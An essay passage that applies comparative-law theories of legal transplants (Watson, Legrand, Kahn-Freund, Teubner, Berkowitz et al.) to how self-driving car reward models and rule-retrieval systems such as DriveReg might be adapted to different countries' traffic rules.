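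Experts in the same city will also disagree with each other, so the relevant figure is the extra disagreement between cities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two experts from the same city differ by 0.15 on average, and that a Londoner and a Sydneysider differ by 0.35. The extra disagreement is 0.20. Researchers then give everyone the same twenty pages of definitions and commentary and repeat the exercise with new clips. On Legrand's premises, the extra disagreement should stay near 0.20, because the experts have to interpret the commentary too. The prediction would fail for this rule if the extra disagreement fell to 0.02, or if the cities had not differed in the first place.

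A line such as "A pedestrian with one foot on the road counts as about to cross" leaves little to interpret, and Legrand's concession about acontextual meaning implies that it should narrow the gap. In fairness, the prediction should therefore be read as applying to ordinary legal text, which is seldom this detailed.

Legrand's and Watson's views lead to different predictions about technical rules. A vague rule about pedestrians would not separate them, because the prediction drawn from Watson's work also includes trouble with rules that depend on custom. A suitable technical rule is "Stop before the line when the light is red", tested with a clip of a car that slows to walking pace and creeps over the line. On Watson's view, experts in both cities should give the clip nearly the same low rating. On Legrand's, experts in a city that tolerates the manoeuvre should rate it higher, even with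 the rule text in front of them.

If Legrand's prediction held, adding more statutes and handbooks to a model's training data would not teach it to judge as people in a given country do. Engineers would need judgements from that country.

### Why Legrand might reject the test

Legrand makes a philosophical claim about what a rule is, and he might not accept any experiment as a test of it. In his 2026 glossary, he writes that numbers are always "someone's numbers" and that comparative lawyers should leave method to biochemistry. In *Comparative Law's Shallows and Hollows* (2025), he offers his own convictions as interpretations, not as objective truth. But he also calls fieldwork a badly needed check on comparative scholarship in the glossary, so he might be more interested in long conversations with the raters than in their scores.

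He also has an answer if the scores agree. In the 1997 essay, he points out that one person can get 6 by multiplying 3 by 2 and another by adding 5 and 1, so the same result does not show the same thinking. By this reasoning, experts in London and Sydney could agree on all hundred clips and still be applying different rules.

For someone training a car, this defence concedes a lot. If the ratings agree on every scene that matters, a car trained on either set will drive the same way, whatever the raters had in mind. But the point about arithmetic is also a useful warning, because a test of a hundred clips can easily miss a scene where the raters disagree. Suppose the Londoners mark a driver down for frightening a pedestrian and the Sydneysiders for risking a fine. They may agree on every clip in the test and then disagree about an empty street with a speed camera.

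### Where the comparison with concept shift fails

The prediction looks like a case of concept shift, in which the right response changes while the situations stay the same. In the earlier example, Buffalo and Manhattan had different rules on turning at a red light. Here the rule text $T$ is the same as well, and only the country $C$ differs:

$$P(Y\mid X,\,T,\,C=\text{Britain})\neq P(Y\mid X,\,T,\,C=\text{Australia})$$

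An engineer who accepts this formula could give the model the name of the country and collect ratings there. Legrand's argument suggests two reasons this simple remedy might fall short.

The formula assumes that $X$ is the same in both countries. A video clip has the same pixels in both, but people may not see the same scene in them. One rater may see a pedestrian waiting to cross where another sees somebody standing about. If engineers give a model descriptions such as "pedestrian waiting", whoever wrote them has already interpreted part of the rule. Raw video would avoid some of this, though the engineers would still have to choose which scenes to film.

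The formula also treats $Y$ as the correct response in each country, but a country may have several competing responses. Ratings can record that 60 percent of Sydney's experts favour one reading and 40 percent another, but they do not show which reading a court would uphold. On Legrand's account, that depends on who holds power in the legal community, and those people may be among the 40 percent.

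## Views that make the outcome depend on the rule and its new setting

Turkish family law is a problem for Watson's view, because Turkey adopted Swiss rules on paper while many Turks kept following their own. Legrand's view has the opposite problem with rules so plain that lawyers in two countries would apply them the same way. Other scholars have tried to avoid both problems by asking which rules transfer well and what kind of country receives them.

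### Kidneys and carburettors

Otto Kahn-Freund, who taught comparative law at Oxford, wanted to tell law reformers when a foreign model would help them and when it would mislead them. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), he placed legal rules along a range from a transplanted kidney, which the body may reject, to a carburettor moved between cars of the same model, which only has to be fitted properly. He put the rules on a shipowner's liability close to the carburettor and the organisation of a country's courts close to the kidney.

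Montesquieu listed climate, soil, religion, customs and the form of government among the things that fit a law to its own people. Kahn-Freund mainly argued that, since 1748, most of these had become smaller obstacles to moving laws between industrialised countries, while the political ones had grown. People in Manchester and Leningrad lived in similar blocks of flats and did similar jobs, so they had similar legal problems with housing and employment. But Manchester had independent trade unions and a government that answered to parliament, and Leningrad had neither. A reformer should therefore ask who held power over a rule in the donor country, and whether anyone held the same power at home.

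England had just copied even details of its new divorce law from Australia and New Zealand, although Montesquieu's reasoning implies that divorce should be one of the hardest subjects on which to borrow, since it touches religion and daily life so closely. Japan, Canada and the Scandinavian countries had also moved towards treating divorce as relief from a failed marriage instead of a remedy for one spouse's fault. Ireland's constitution still forbade divorce, and Kahn-Freund probably concluded too quickly that only the political power of the Catholic hierarchy could explain the ban. A clear majority of Irish voters refused to lift it in 1986, and it is hard to say how much of that result came from the bishops' power and how much from ordinary Catholics' beliefs.

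Kahn-Freund's best example came from his own field, labour law. The Industrial Relations Act 1971 brought into Britain the American idea that an agreement between a union and an employer is a binding contract. In America such an agreement was usually an explicit written document for one plant, which a judge could interpret. In Britain it was often a stage in continuous bargaining, and much of it rested on unwritten custom. Kahn-Freund expected Britain to reject the transplant, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1974. The Act also protected individual workers against unfair dismissal, using a diluted version of a German rule, and that protection survived the repeal.

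Even technical rules did not always move easily. Britain accepted international rules on bills of lading, the documents for a ship's cargo, but refused them on bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money. Kahn-Freund blamed British lawyers, who had successfully codified the law on bills of exchange in 1882 and did not want to lose their work. They also disliked a continental rule that protects an honest buyer of a forged bill.

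Traffic law has no obvious place on this range. Kahn-Freund thought the obstacles were "least formidable in all that relates to trade and transport", but the transport law he discussed mostly concerned the carriage of goods and passengers. He thought they were strongest in family law, inheritance and criminal law, including the way a country administers its criminal law. Running a red light is an offence, and police enforce the rule against it. The wording of the rule therefore seems easy to move, like the carburettor, while its enforcement seems harder to move, like the kidney.

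### Germany's green arrow

Kahn-Freund used divided Germany to show how strong a purely political obstacle could be. He argued that East and West Germans were still one nation, and that their social and economic conditions would have let rules pass between the two states. Only politics made the idea seem "ludicrous and even frivolous". The Berlin Wall fell sixteen years after he gave the lecture, and western Germany then adopted a traffic rule from the east.

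In East Germany, a small green-arrow sign beside a traffic light allowed drivers to turn right on red. A federal regulation of 14 December 1993 introduced the sign throughout Germany, according to the German parliament's petitions committee (Petitionsausschuss des Bundestags). The federal government and the states had agreed that the arrow could improve traffic flow at particular junctions. The Federal Highway Research Institute had also studied it and could not demonstrate any substantial loss of safety for pedestrians or vehicles.

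Prestige, one of Watson's factors, does not explain the arrow's survival well. East German law had little prestige in 1993, and reunification mostly extended West German law to the east, though the traffic regulations in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (1970), as they stood in December 2010, still included a note on special provisions under the unification treaty. Lawmakers seem to have kept the arrow because it was useful, and it probably helped that millions of eastern drivers already knew it.

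The main change was where the rule applied, and the rule's form made that change easy. Drivers may turn only where there is a sign, as in Sydney, and must first stop and not obstruct or endanger anyone. Local authorities could therefore choose individual junctions for the arrow. An American-style rule, which allows the turn wherever no sign forbids it, would have altered every junction in western Germany at once.

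Niestegge, Schüller and colleagues, in *Pilotversuch des Rechtsabbiegens von Rad Fahrenden bei Rot*, tested a version of the arrow for cyclists at 43 sites in nine cities. According to Niestegge (2023), in *Rechtsabbiegen von Radfahrenden bei Rot*, cyclists obeyed the duty to stop in only 6 percent of cases. Many had already turned right on red when it was illegal, and most still did so without stopping after the signs went up, so their behaviour stayed roughly the same even though the rule had changed from a ban to a conditional permission.

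The researchers also looked for side effects. Cyclists going straight on obeyed the red light about as often as before, so the new permission did not noticeably weaken the prohibition. The share of cyclists riding on the pavement fell from 40 to 30 percent, and the team could not demonstrate a systematic increase in danger. Observers counted for only three hours on one day in each period, and cyclists have more reason than drivers to avoid stopping, because they must pedal back up to speed. Still, the result resembles the FHWA's old figures for American drivers, many of whom also used the permission and ignored the condition.

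Austria tried to borrow the idea of right turns on red for cars but made little progress. *Pilotversuch Rechtsabbiegen bei Rot*, a summary from the Austrian transport ministry (BMK), describes criteria for choosing junctions that researchers modelled on the German ones. The trial was due to start in spring 2019, but complex planning requirements delayed it, and the project ended before anyone could observe the results. Austria shares a language and much of its legal tradition with Germany, and the rule is highly technical. The case suggests that a rule can fail for reasons that have little to do with its wording or with local manners, although planning problems are not quite the political obstacle Kahn-Freund had in mind.

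### Which driving rules should move worst

Kahn-Freund's range, applied to training targets, suggests that customs should transfer worse than technical rules. Watson's history suggests much the same. But Kahn-Freund also thought that customs were becoming a weaker obstacle between industrialised countries, and that the rules most closely connected to a country's institutions would be the hardest to transfer.

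Suppose engineers move a car from Munich to Lyon. Stopping before the line at a red light is a technical rule. Custom determines how small a gap a driver may take when two queues merge. Institutions determine how far a driver can exceed the speed limit before the police act, and that tolerance can change within a week if the police receive new instructions, even though the road and the drivers' manners stay the same.

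The engineers could classify a few hundred traffic scenes in this way before testing anything, train a policy on ratings from Munich, and have experts in both cities rate how it drives. If Kahn-Freund is also right about training targets, the Lyon ratings should be slightly below the Munich ratings on technical rules, further below on customs, and furthest below where police and courts decide what drivers can do. If the gap were largest on customs, Montesquieu's older view would fit better. Equal gaps would mean that the range does not help engineers.

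British lawyers rejected a workable foreign solution for bills of exchange partly because they were attached to their own, and raters may do the same. As a precaution, an expert rating clips in Lyon should not know which ones show a car trained in Munich.

### How forty-nine countries got their law

Kahn-Freund relied on examples rather than measurements. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) compared 49 countries to find out whether the law a country received mattered more than how the country received it. Other economists had already sorted the same countries into English, French, German and Scandinavian legal families and found that investors had the best legal protection in the English family. Some readers concluded that a poor country should adopt English common law.

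Berkowitz and colleagues classified each country by what happened when it first acquired a comprehensive legal system, mostly in the nineteenth century.

| Group | Countries | How the country got its law | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 10 | developed it largely at home | France, Germany, United States |
| Receptive transplant | 11 | adapted foreign law, already knew its principles, or both | Japan, Australia, Italy |
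| Unreceptive transplant | 28 | took foreign law without either advantage | Colombia, India, Turkey |

Japan counts as having adapted its law because its lawmakers spent decades working through French and German models and left room for local custom. Australia counts as familiar with English law because its settlers brought it with them. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators removed the requirement that the state approve new companies, apparently without considering how that would affect business. They made approval compulsory near the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed the requirement.

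The outcome is what the paper calls legality, meaning how well a country's legal institutions work. It combines five ratings from 1980 to 1995: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks that the government will seize property or break its contracts. Each rating runs from zero to ten. A statistical method called principal component analysis supplied the weights, which range from 0.35 to 0.58, and the combined score kept 84.6 percent of the variation in the five ratings. The scores run from 8.5 to 21.9. The equation that best fitted them was

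$$\text{Legality}=16.73-3.02\,U-2.06\,F+4.27\,O$$

Here $U$ is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, $F$ is 1 for a country in the French legal family, and $O$ is 1 for a member of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Otherwise each is 0. Colombia, an unreceptive transplant in the French family, has a predicted score of 11.65. If it had been receptive to the same law, the prediction would be 14.67. The gap of 3.02 is about 70 percent of a standard deviation, while belonging to the French family lowers the score by about 48 percent of one. The equation has no separate term for receptive transplants because Berkowitz and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the origin countries. They called the unreceptive countries' disadvantage the *transplant effect*.

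The rule texts differed much less. On an index of shareholders' statutory rights, the origin countries averaged 3.00, the receptive transplants 3.27 and the unreceptive ones 2.89, with no statistically significant differences. So countries with about equally protective statutes had courts and officials of very different quality. The paper cites China, where many firms in the early twentieth century called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

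The effect on income was indirect. Unreceptive countries had weaker legal institutions, and countries with weaker institutions were poorer, but how a country had received its law did not otherwise help predict its income. By the paper's calculation, Colombia would have had an income per person of about $3,785 in 1994, instead of $1,400, if it had been receptive. That number is better read as an illustration of the equation than as an estimate of what careful drafting in the 1850s would have achieved.

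The study's weak point is the classification on which its results depend. More than a century later, someone who knew which countries had prospered had to decide whether each had adapted its law. Berkowitz and colleagues checked some disputed cases. When they counted Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, the handicap grew slightly, to 3.47. With different ratings from 1997 and 1998, it rose to 87 percent of a standard deviation, while the effect of the French family became weaker and less certain. These checks ease doubts about individual countries, but they can't rule out a general tendency to see careful adaptation in countries that prospered.

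The groups also differ in OECD membership. At the beginning of 1994, only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged, compared with 18 of the other 21. Once the equation controls for membership, much of the evidence comes from comparing three receptive non-members (Argentina, Chile and Israel) with 24 unreceptive ones. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that bad transplants may have kept countries out of the OECD, in which case the equation understates the damage. Whatever made some countries rich may also have improved their courts. In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, settlers who knew English law also brought money, schooling and trading connections, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from those of legal familiarity.

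### Choosing a donor or adapting the law

Despite these doubts, the paper leads to the prediction that local adaptation should matter more for reward models than the choice of donor. Suppose engineers need a reward model for Warsaw and can start from a Californian or a German one. They test each against Warsaw experts before and after adding a thousand local ratings. In this invented example, the average error falls from 0.30 to 0.12 for the Californian model and from 0.24 to 0.11 for the German one. Choosing the better donor reduces the error by at most 0.06, while adapting either model reduces it by at least 0.13, which would fit the prediction. The prediction would be wrong for that pair if the German model without local ratings did better than the Californian one with them.

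Two details of the original study affect how to read such a test. The study counts familiarity with a law as a form of receptiveness, and familiarity depends partly on where the law comes from. A British reward model may suit Sydney better than a Californian one because people drive on the left in both Britain and Sydney, and this would not contradict the finding about legal families. The study also counts only four countries (Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan) as receptive through adaptation alone, so the evidence for adaptation is weaker than the main result suggests.

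Berkowitz and colleagues also count a country as having adapted a foreign rule if it studied the alternatives and then kept the rule unchanged. By that standard, an engineer who asks experts in Warsaw about a Californian scoring rule and keeps it because they approve has adapted it too. The amount of a model that changed would therefore be a poor measure of adaptation.

Adaptation also doesn't carry over to the next country. Venezuela and Uruguay borrowed from Chile and Argentina, which had adapted their law, yet the study classifies both borrowers as unreceptive. Similarly, a reward model that engineers have carefully adjusted to Warsaw would still be foreign in Vilnius.

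### Good faith in British contract law

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist then at the London School of Economics, thought the main mistake in the debate was treating the recipient country as fixed. In *Legal Irritants* (1998), he argued that a foreign rule sets off changes in the system that receives it, and that those changes alter the rule in turn. He called such a rule a *legal irritant*. He thought the word "transplant" was misleading because it left only two possible outcomes, rejection or successful integration.

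His example was a 1993 European directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. It defines a term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Good faith was an old idea in continental law, but the British judges who now had to apply it had recently rejected a general duty of good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

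German courts had used good faith to create extra duties between contracting parties, stop them from abusing their contractual rights, and rewrite contracts when circumstances changed. Teubner connected this with the German economy, where banks financed firms for long periods, suppliers and customers worked together for years, and business associations negotiated common standards. In Britain, finance was more short-term, associations were weaker and firms relied more on competition, so a duty to cooperate would have little existing cooperation to support it. He expected British judges to use good faith instead to limit what powerful companies could do to weaker parties.

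In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), the House of Lords considered a clause that limited a seed merchant's liability. The whole trade had used similar clauses for years, and the judges counted that against the clause. In Germany, the good-faith test is the same whether one company or a business association drafted the standard terms, and courts can draw on standards that associations have negotiated with each other. British judges would more often have to work out for themselves what was fair.

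Teubner explained such differences by how closely law is connected to other parts of social life. Under *loose coupling*, legal and social rules develop separately and affect each other mainly when somebody brings a case. Under *tight coupling*, law and another area, such as business, politics or medicine, constantly adjust to each other. A loosely coupled rule is easier to move, although the recipient country's lawyers will still interpret it by their own methods. Moving a tightly coupled rule also disturbs people in the connected area, who react for their own reasons.

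For example, suppose a court strikes out a term that lets a phone company raise its prices whenever it likes. Lawyers see this as a ruling on fairness, but the company treats it as lost revenue and writes a new term that links prices to inflation. Customers then challenge the choice of inflation index, and judges have to decide a question the original rule didn't cover. Teubner expected this to continue until both sides reached a temporary balance. Because businesses differ between countries, the balance would too, so a directive meant to unify European contract law could create new differences.

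Teubner thought Kahn-Freund had overrated politics because Kahn-Freund was writing during the Cold War, and that economic differences had since become more important. He agreed with Legrand that the recipient remakes the rule, but denied that a whole national culture does this, because he thought modern law was closely tied to only some parts of society.

Events have fit the theory fairly well. Twenty years after the directive, English judges had neither rejected the idea of a general duty of good faith nor agreed on how to treat it. In *On a Clear Day, You Can See the Continent* (2015), the Dutch contract lawyer van Dunné discusses two High Court decisions that revived the debate, *Yam Seng* and *Mid Essex Hospital*. The Court of Appeal overturned *Mid Essex Hospital* in 2013.

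However, almost any long argument would fit that description. Teubner also allowed that a country might reject a foreign rule, so the only clear evidence against him would be a country quietly absorbing a rule without any change to the rule or its surroundings. His narrower guess is easier to test. He expected British good faith to develop case by case, around familiar relationships such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, without the abstract system German scholars had built.

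### When other road users react to the car

Driving is tightly coupled in much the same way, because everyone on the road adjusts to everyone else. Teubner wrote about law and business, but his argument suggests by analogy that a deployed system will change the local behaviour it was trained on. A self-driving car drives in the same traffic its ratings came from, and other people can learn how it behaves.

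Consider a pedestrian who wants to cross where cars are not obliged to stop. Suppose that stepping out saves ten seconds if the driver yields, and that having to jump back is as bad as losing sixty. If drivers yield 80 percent of the time, the average result of stepping out is

$$0.8\times10-0.2\times60=-4$$

so it is better to wait. Now suppose that driverless cars, which always yield, make up 40 percent of the traffic, and that pedestrians can't tell them apart. The chance that the next car yields rises to 88 percent, and the average result becomes a gain of 1.6 seconds. In this example pedestrians should start stepping out once about 29 percent of cars are driverless. If they can recognise the cars, they may begin with the first one.

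The engineers' data would then be out of date. At first only $P(X)$ changes, because a scene that used to be rare has become common. Later $P(Y|X)$ may change too, since experts who see people step out every day may start to expect drivers to slow down for anyone near the kerb. If the engineers respond by making the car more assertive, pedestrians have a reason to change their behaviour again.

The reaction may be small. In the German trial, a new permission to turn right on red hardly changed how cyclists going straight on treated the light. Pedestrians may also be more cautious than the calculation assumes, because a mistake can kill them. To measure the effect, researchers would need observations from before the cars arrived and from a similar district without them. If the share of pedestrians who step out rose from 10 to 18 percent where the cars operate and from 10 to 13 percent where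 they don't, about five percentage points of the increase could reasonably be attributed to the cars. Experts could also rate the old clips again to show whether ideas of good driving had changed along with behaviour.

Teubner's argument implies that the reaction to a transplanted rule will differ from place to place. In a city where drivers push into any gap, they may learn to cut in front of a car that always brakes. Where drivers usually wait their turn, they may barely change how they drive, or may even copy the car's caution. Engineers who measured the reaction in the first city could not assume that the same correction would work in the second.

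## Three ways to make a model follow national rules

Engineers who want a car to drive properly in several countries can train a separate model for each country, train one model on driving from all of them, or have the car look up the local rules as it drives. Each approach relies on an assumption about what stays the same when a rule moves from one country to another, though the engineers don't describe it in those terms.

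### One reward model per country

Ullrich and colleagues propose teaching a model general driving once, then adding what is specific to each country. They reject using a single driving style everywhere, because a defensive car does well among cautious drivers but badly among aggressive ones, and an aggressive car does the opposite. They also reject training a new model from scratch for every country and every type of car, because it would cost too much.

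The general part is a base model that turns sensor data into a planned trajectory. It learns in a generic simulation with ideal sensors, on the assumption that a model that fails there would also fail on real roads. Engineers then tune a copy of it for each country, using a reward model trained on local experts' ratings. Finally, they fit each national model to particular vehicles by replacing the ideal sensors with the ones the car will have, training the model further, and testing it in simulation. On a real car, the software first plans every move without carrying it out, and only later takes control.

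The argument for ratings is that judging a trajectory is easier than planning one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving it. An expert may be unable to say how much room a cyclist needs on a narrow uphill street, but can see when a car passes too close. With ratings, nobody has to work out the requirements of law, custom and ethics by hand and turn them into a reward formula, which is hard to do well even for one country.

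Ullrich and colleagues expect other benefits too. People without technical training can follow a record that consists of a scene, a trajectory and a rating, so the public could dispute particular ratings. The design also separates technology from rules and expectations, which change at different speeds. Engineers can tune a better driving model with the reward models they already have. A country that changes its rules can update its reward model without waiting for any carmaker's software, and several carmakers could share the result.

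Countries would also share what their cars learn. When a car meets an unforeseen danger, engineers would classify the cause as general, specific to the environment or specific to the vehicle's equipment. General causes would go into the training data for the base model, so that ideally only one car meets each danger unprepared. A child chasing a ball into the road would presumably count as general, but a driver flashing headlights would not, since that means "go ahead" in some places and "get out of my way" in others. How to sort such cases automatically is an open question.

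All of this is a concept that has not been tested in experiments. Ullrich and colleagues say they cannot quantify the gains because there is no existing system to compare with. They still call the gains "foreseeably large" even if only one company used the scheme, which is plausible but not based on any measurement. They also don't know how many scenes and trajectories a valid national reward model needs, how best to show trajectories to the experts, or who would pay for the model and maintain it.

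### Whether national borders are the right ones

In the proposal, country borders are the logical place to separate reward models, and a car could switch models when it crosses one. A single model could also serve several similar countries, such as those in the EU, which could greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. If a valid reward model took 50,000 ratings (an invented number), separate models for the EU's 27 members would take 1.35 million, compared with 50,000 for a shared model.

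But the EU includes Ireland, Malta and Cyprus, where people drive on the left. Germany lets drivers turn right on red where there is a green arrow sign, while Austria never completed its trial of the idea. A country can also be too large a unit, since a single American reward model would have to cover both Buffalo, where turning right on red is generally allowed, and Manhattan, where it is generally banned.

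For Ullrich and colleagues, one of the two major challenges for their concept is deciding how large an area each reward model should cover. Engineers could measure how similar two countries are by testing each country's reward model on the other's expert ratings. If a model trained on Austrian ratings predicted German ratings about as well as new Austrian ones, the two countries could perhaps share a model. But average accuracy could be high even if the experts disagreed completely about the green arrow, so engineers would also have to check the scenes where the two countries' statutes differ.

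### Driving skill and national norms

The per-country design assumes that general driving skill can be separated from national norms. This is consistent with Watson's view. In his example of the dead horse, five legal systems shared their concepts and differed in a few settings, and here the countries would share a base model and differ in what they reward. The assumption seems right for keeping a car in its lane or braking for a wall. Merging is harder to separate from national norms, because whether a gap is large enough depends on whether the driver behind will brake. The simulation's designer has to decide how the other drivers behave, and if they brake politely, the base model learns one place's custom as though it were a general skill. The proposal partly allows for this by suggesting that engineers could use a different pedestrian-prediction module in each country.

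Fitting the model to a vehicle after national tuning could change what the national experts taught it. A car with cheap cameras may detect so little at dusk that it has to drive more cautiously than local experts would like. Engineers could do the national tuning last instead, but they would have to repeat it for every type of car.

The ratings are closer to Legrand's view of a rule. A local expert who gives a trajectory 0.6 has combined the rule text, local custom and a sense of right and wrong in one number, and may not be able to say how much each contributed. Ratings differ from Sudoku in this respect, because a finished Sudoku is right or wrong in every country. The categories are also hard to separate on paper. In their overview of national differences, Ullrich and colleagues class tolerance of traffic violations as cultural, along with honking and pedestrian habits, and class matters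 such as vehicle approval, liability and insurance as legal. Kahn-Freund would probably have put tolerance of violations under institutions, because it depends so much on the police.

A single score that mixes legality with custom is hard to update when circumstances change. Suppose a delivery van is blocking a narrow street. A local expert gives 0.6 to a trajectory that crosses a solid line to get past, because this is illegal but everybody does it. The expert also gives 0.6 to a trajectory that waits behind the van for ten minutes, because this is legal but infuriates everyone behind. If the police start fining drivers who cross the line, the first score should fall, but nothing in the data shows that it depended on police tolerance. The engineers would have to ask the experts again, possibly about thousands of scenes. Separate ratings for legality and custom would make the update easier,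 if experts can keep the two apart.

### One model trained on driving from everywhere

Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, argues that such software does not need a separate version for each country. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that a single model drove in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining or region-specific code. Wayve counted more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas and all of it under human supervision. Tech.eu's *Wayve raises $1.2B at $8.6B valuation to scale embodied AI* (2026) gives a later total of more than 500 cities and says the training data came from over 70 countries. These claims come from Wayve, which sells the software to carmakers on the promise that it needs little local work.

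The argument for pooling data is that most driving is alike everywhere, while the situations that cause trouble are rare in any one place. Wayve collects data with its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. Carmakers and other fleets add smaller amounts that would not be enough to train a capable model on their own. According to a company chart in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, models trained on a mixture of British and American driving had lower error in every region, including Germany, which was not in their training data. If that is right, footage from San Francisco improves driving in London, and a country that insisted on using only its own data would get cars that drive worse.

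Pooling also handles conflicting rules surprisingly well. In the earlier example, ratings from Buffalo and Manhattan cancelled out because nobody had recorded the city. Video from a car contains many clues to its location, such as the side of the road, the signs and the lane markings. A model can therefore learn different responses for different places without anyone dividing the data by place, and it may also learn local habits that aren't in any statute. In the terms used for concept shift, the place is already part of the situation $X$.

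This only works for visible differences. A red light in Manhattan looks much like one in Buffalo, although drivers can generally turn right on red only in Buffalo. A model trained only on British and American driving would face a similar problem when turning right in Munich at a red light with no green arrow. British drivers wait at red lights, and American drivers often turn. German traffic keeps right, as American traffic does, so the model might turn, which would be illegal.

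A chart of average error could easily hide that mistake. In an invented example, the scenes where countries' rules differ make up 2 percent of all driving. A pooled model with an error of 0.17 in ordinary scenes and 0.60 in those few has an average of

$$0.98\times0.17+0.02\times0.60\approx0.18$$

which beats a model with an error of 0.20 everywhere. The pooled model is better on average and much worse exactly where the law changes.

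The city counts are also weak evidence, because a city where Wayve has no data is seldom in a country where it has none. By Wayve's figures, 62 percent of the first 90 cities were new to its test fleet. For 47 percent it had only sparse data from partners, and for 14 percent, or about 13 cities, it had no data. But a model that has learned to drive in London has already been exposed to most British traffic rules before it reaches Leeds. UKTN (2025) reported that the company's earlier claim to have adapted to American traffic laws also rested on local driving, in that case 500 hours. The published totals count cities and hours rather than broken rules or interventions by the supervisors, so they show that the model can get around in many places but provide little evidence of whether it obeys the law there.

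A model that learns by imitating drivers also learns how they apply a rule rather than the rule's text. A car that imitated the drivers in the FHWA study would often turn right on red without stopping, so it would fit in with American traffic while breaking the law.

In September 2026, Wayve and Uber launched supervised rides in London (Wayve, 2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally require a human on board. Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it. Even a model with no national version needs national permission. Because the rides are supervised, they will not yet show how the model drives without a human to correct it.

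### Looking up the law at the junction

Developers can also keep the law in its original wording until the car has to apply it. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, DriveReg, built for Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore.

1. A model that handles images and text describes the scene from the car's cameras, with most attention to the signs, markings and road users that matter for the planned manoeuvre. It turns the description into a short search query.
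2. A search program converts the query and every paragraph of the city's legal documents into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It selects the closest paragraphs, splits them into sentences, and selects the closest sentences.
3. A language model discards the rules that don't apply and sorts the rest into mandatory rules and safety advice.
4. For each action the car could take, such as turning left while slowing down, the language model gives two verdicts and cites the rules behind them.

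The compliance verdict $l_c$ is 1 if the action $a$ breaks no mandatory rule. The safety verdict $l_s$ is 1 if the action also follows the safety advice. The car may then choose from the set

$$A^*=\{a\in A_{cand}\mid l_c(a)=1 \text{ and } l_s(a)=1\}$$

where $A_{cand}$ contains the actions that fit the planned route. In one scene from Boston, the car approaches an empty crosswalk. Speeding up would be legal, but it goes against the advice to take care near crosswalks, so DriveReg rules it out.

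For Boston, Cai and colleagues used the city's traffic rules, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases on traffic violations and ten American driving norms. The car therefore gets some written information about how the rules work in practice. But the norms describe only lawful behaviour, so the car gets no information about which violations the police and other drivers tolerate.

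The researchers tested DriveReg with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, on 360 written scenarios and 140 real scenes, and counted how often its verdicts matched their labels. In the 60 hardest written scenarios, without any documents, GPT-4o judged compliance correctly for 86 percent of actions. Adding the retrieved rules raised this to 95 percent, and DriveReg's full reasoning procedure raised it to 99 percent, so most of the gain came from the text of the law. In the 300 ordinary scenarios, the figures were 91, 93 and 98 percent. The text probably helped less there because the model could already apply the common rules. Models without the documents tended to miss local rules, such as Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane except when passing or preparing to turn left.

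The results for the real scenes were less even.

| City | Compliance, GPT-4o alone | Compliance, DriveReg | Safety, GPT-4o alone | Safety, DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 86% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Los Angeles | 91% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Singapore | 84% | 91% | 89% | 93% |

In the two American cities, the documents improved the verdicts on law but hardly changed those on safety, which suggests that general knowledge is more useful for judging whether driving is safe than whether it is legal. We can't tell from the table whether Singapore's low starting score reflects a bias towards American law, because Boston started almost as low and the Los Angeles scenes came from a different collection.

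Cai and colleagues labelled the actions according to the same kind of legal documents that DriveReg uses. The scores therefore show that it can apply written rules much as the researchers did, but not that police or drivers in Singapore would agree. Some of DriveReg's errors had nothing to do with law, as when it mistook a solid lane marking for a broken one. The list of possible actions is also coarse. It includes turning right but has no separate action for stopping completely first, which California requires at a red light.

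In one of the real scenes, DriveReg correctly rejected a right turn on red in Singapore. Cai and colleagues present this as a success with local law, because Americans may often turn right on red. But Singaporeans drive on the left, so their right turn crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in America. A harder test would be a *left* turn on red in Singapore, with and without the sign that allows it. A system that had only swapped the directions in the American rule would turn in both cases, even though the turn is illegal without the sign.

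DriveReg also ran in a car in Los Angeles while a human drove. It took about two seconds to make a decision with full reasons and about one second without them. At 50 km/h a car travels 28 metres in two seconds, so the system could help plan a turn but could not handle an emergency. Faster models would ease this problem.

### Law as a guide for AI in general

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, make a much broader case for building AI systems that follow the law. They want a system to obey the rules that would bind a human in its place, even where those rules don't legally apply to software. For example, an AI that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims. They argue that AI companies now mostly write the rules for how their systems behave, with little public say. Law, at least in a democracy, comes from a public process, and courts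 have tested it in real disputes.

Law also changes through existing institutions. If New York City voted to allow right turns on red, a system like DriveReg would need one new document, while a reward model would need new ratings of many junctions. Somebody would still have to keep the documents current, and Kolt and colleagues point out that the tests of legal compliance would need updating too.

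Jack Boeglin, a legal scholar and one of their co-authors, goes further in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026). He argues that people usually treat law as an umpire that penalises an AI system's mistakes, when it could also be a coach. The law contains a great deal of material to learn from, with general principles in statutes and worked examples in court decisions. He also thinks that lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is ethical, citing the fact that American appeals courts uphold over 90 percent of the lower-court decisions they review. That figure is weak evidence about how well lawyers in different countries would agree, because it comes from a single court system in which appeals judges defer to trial judges on many points.

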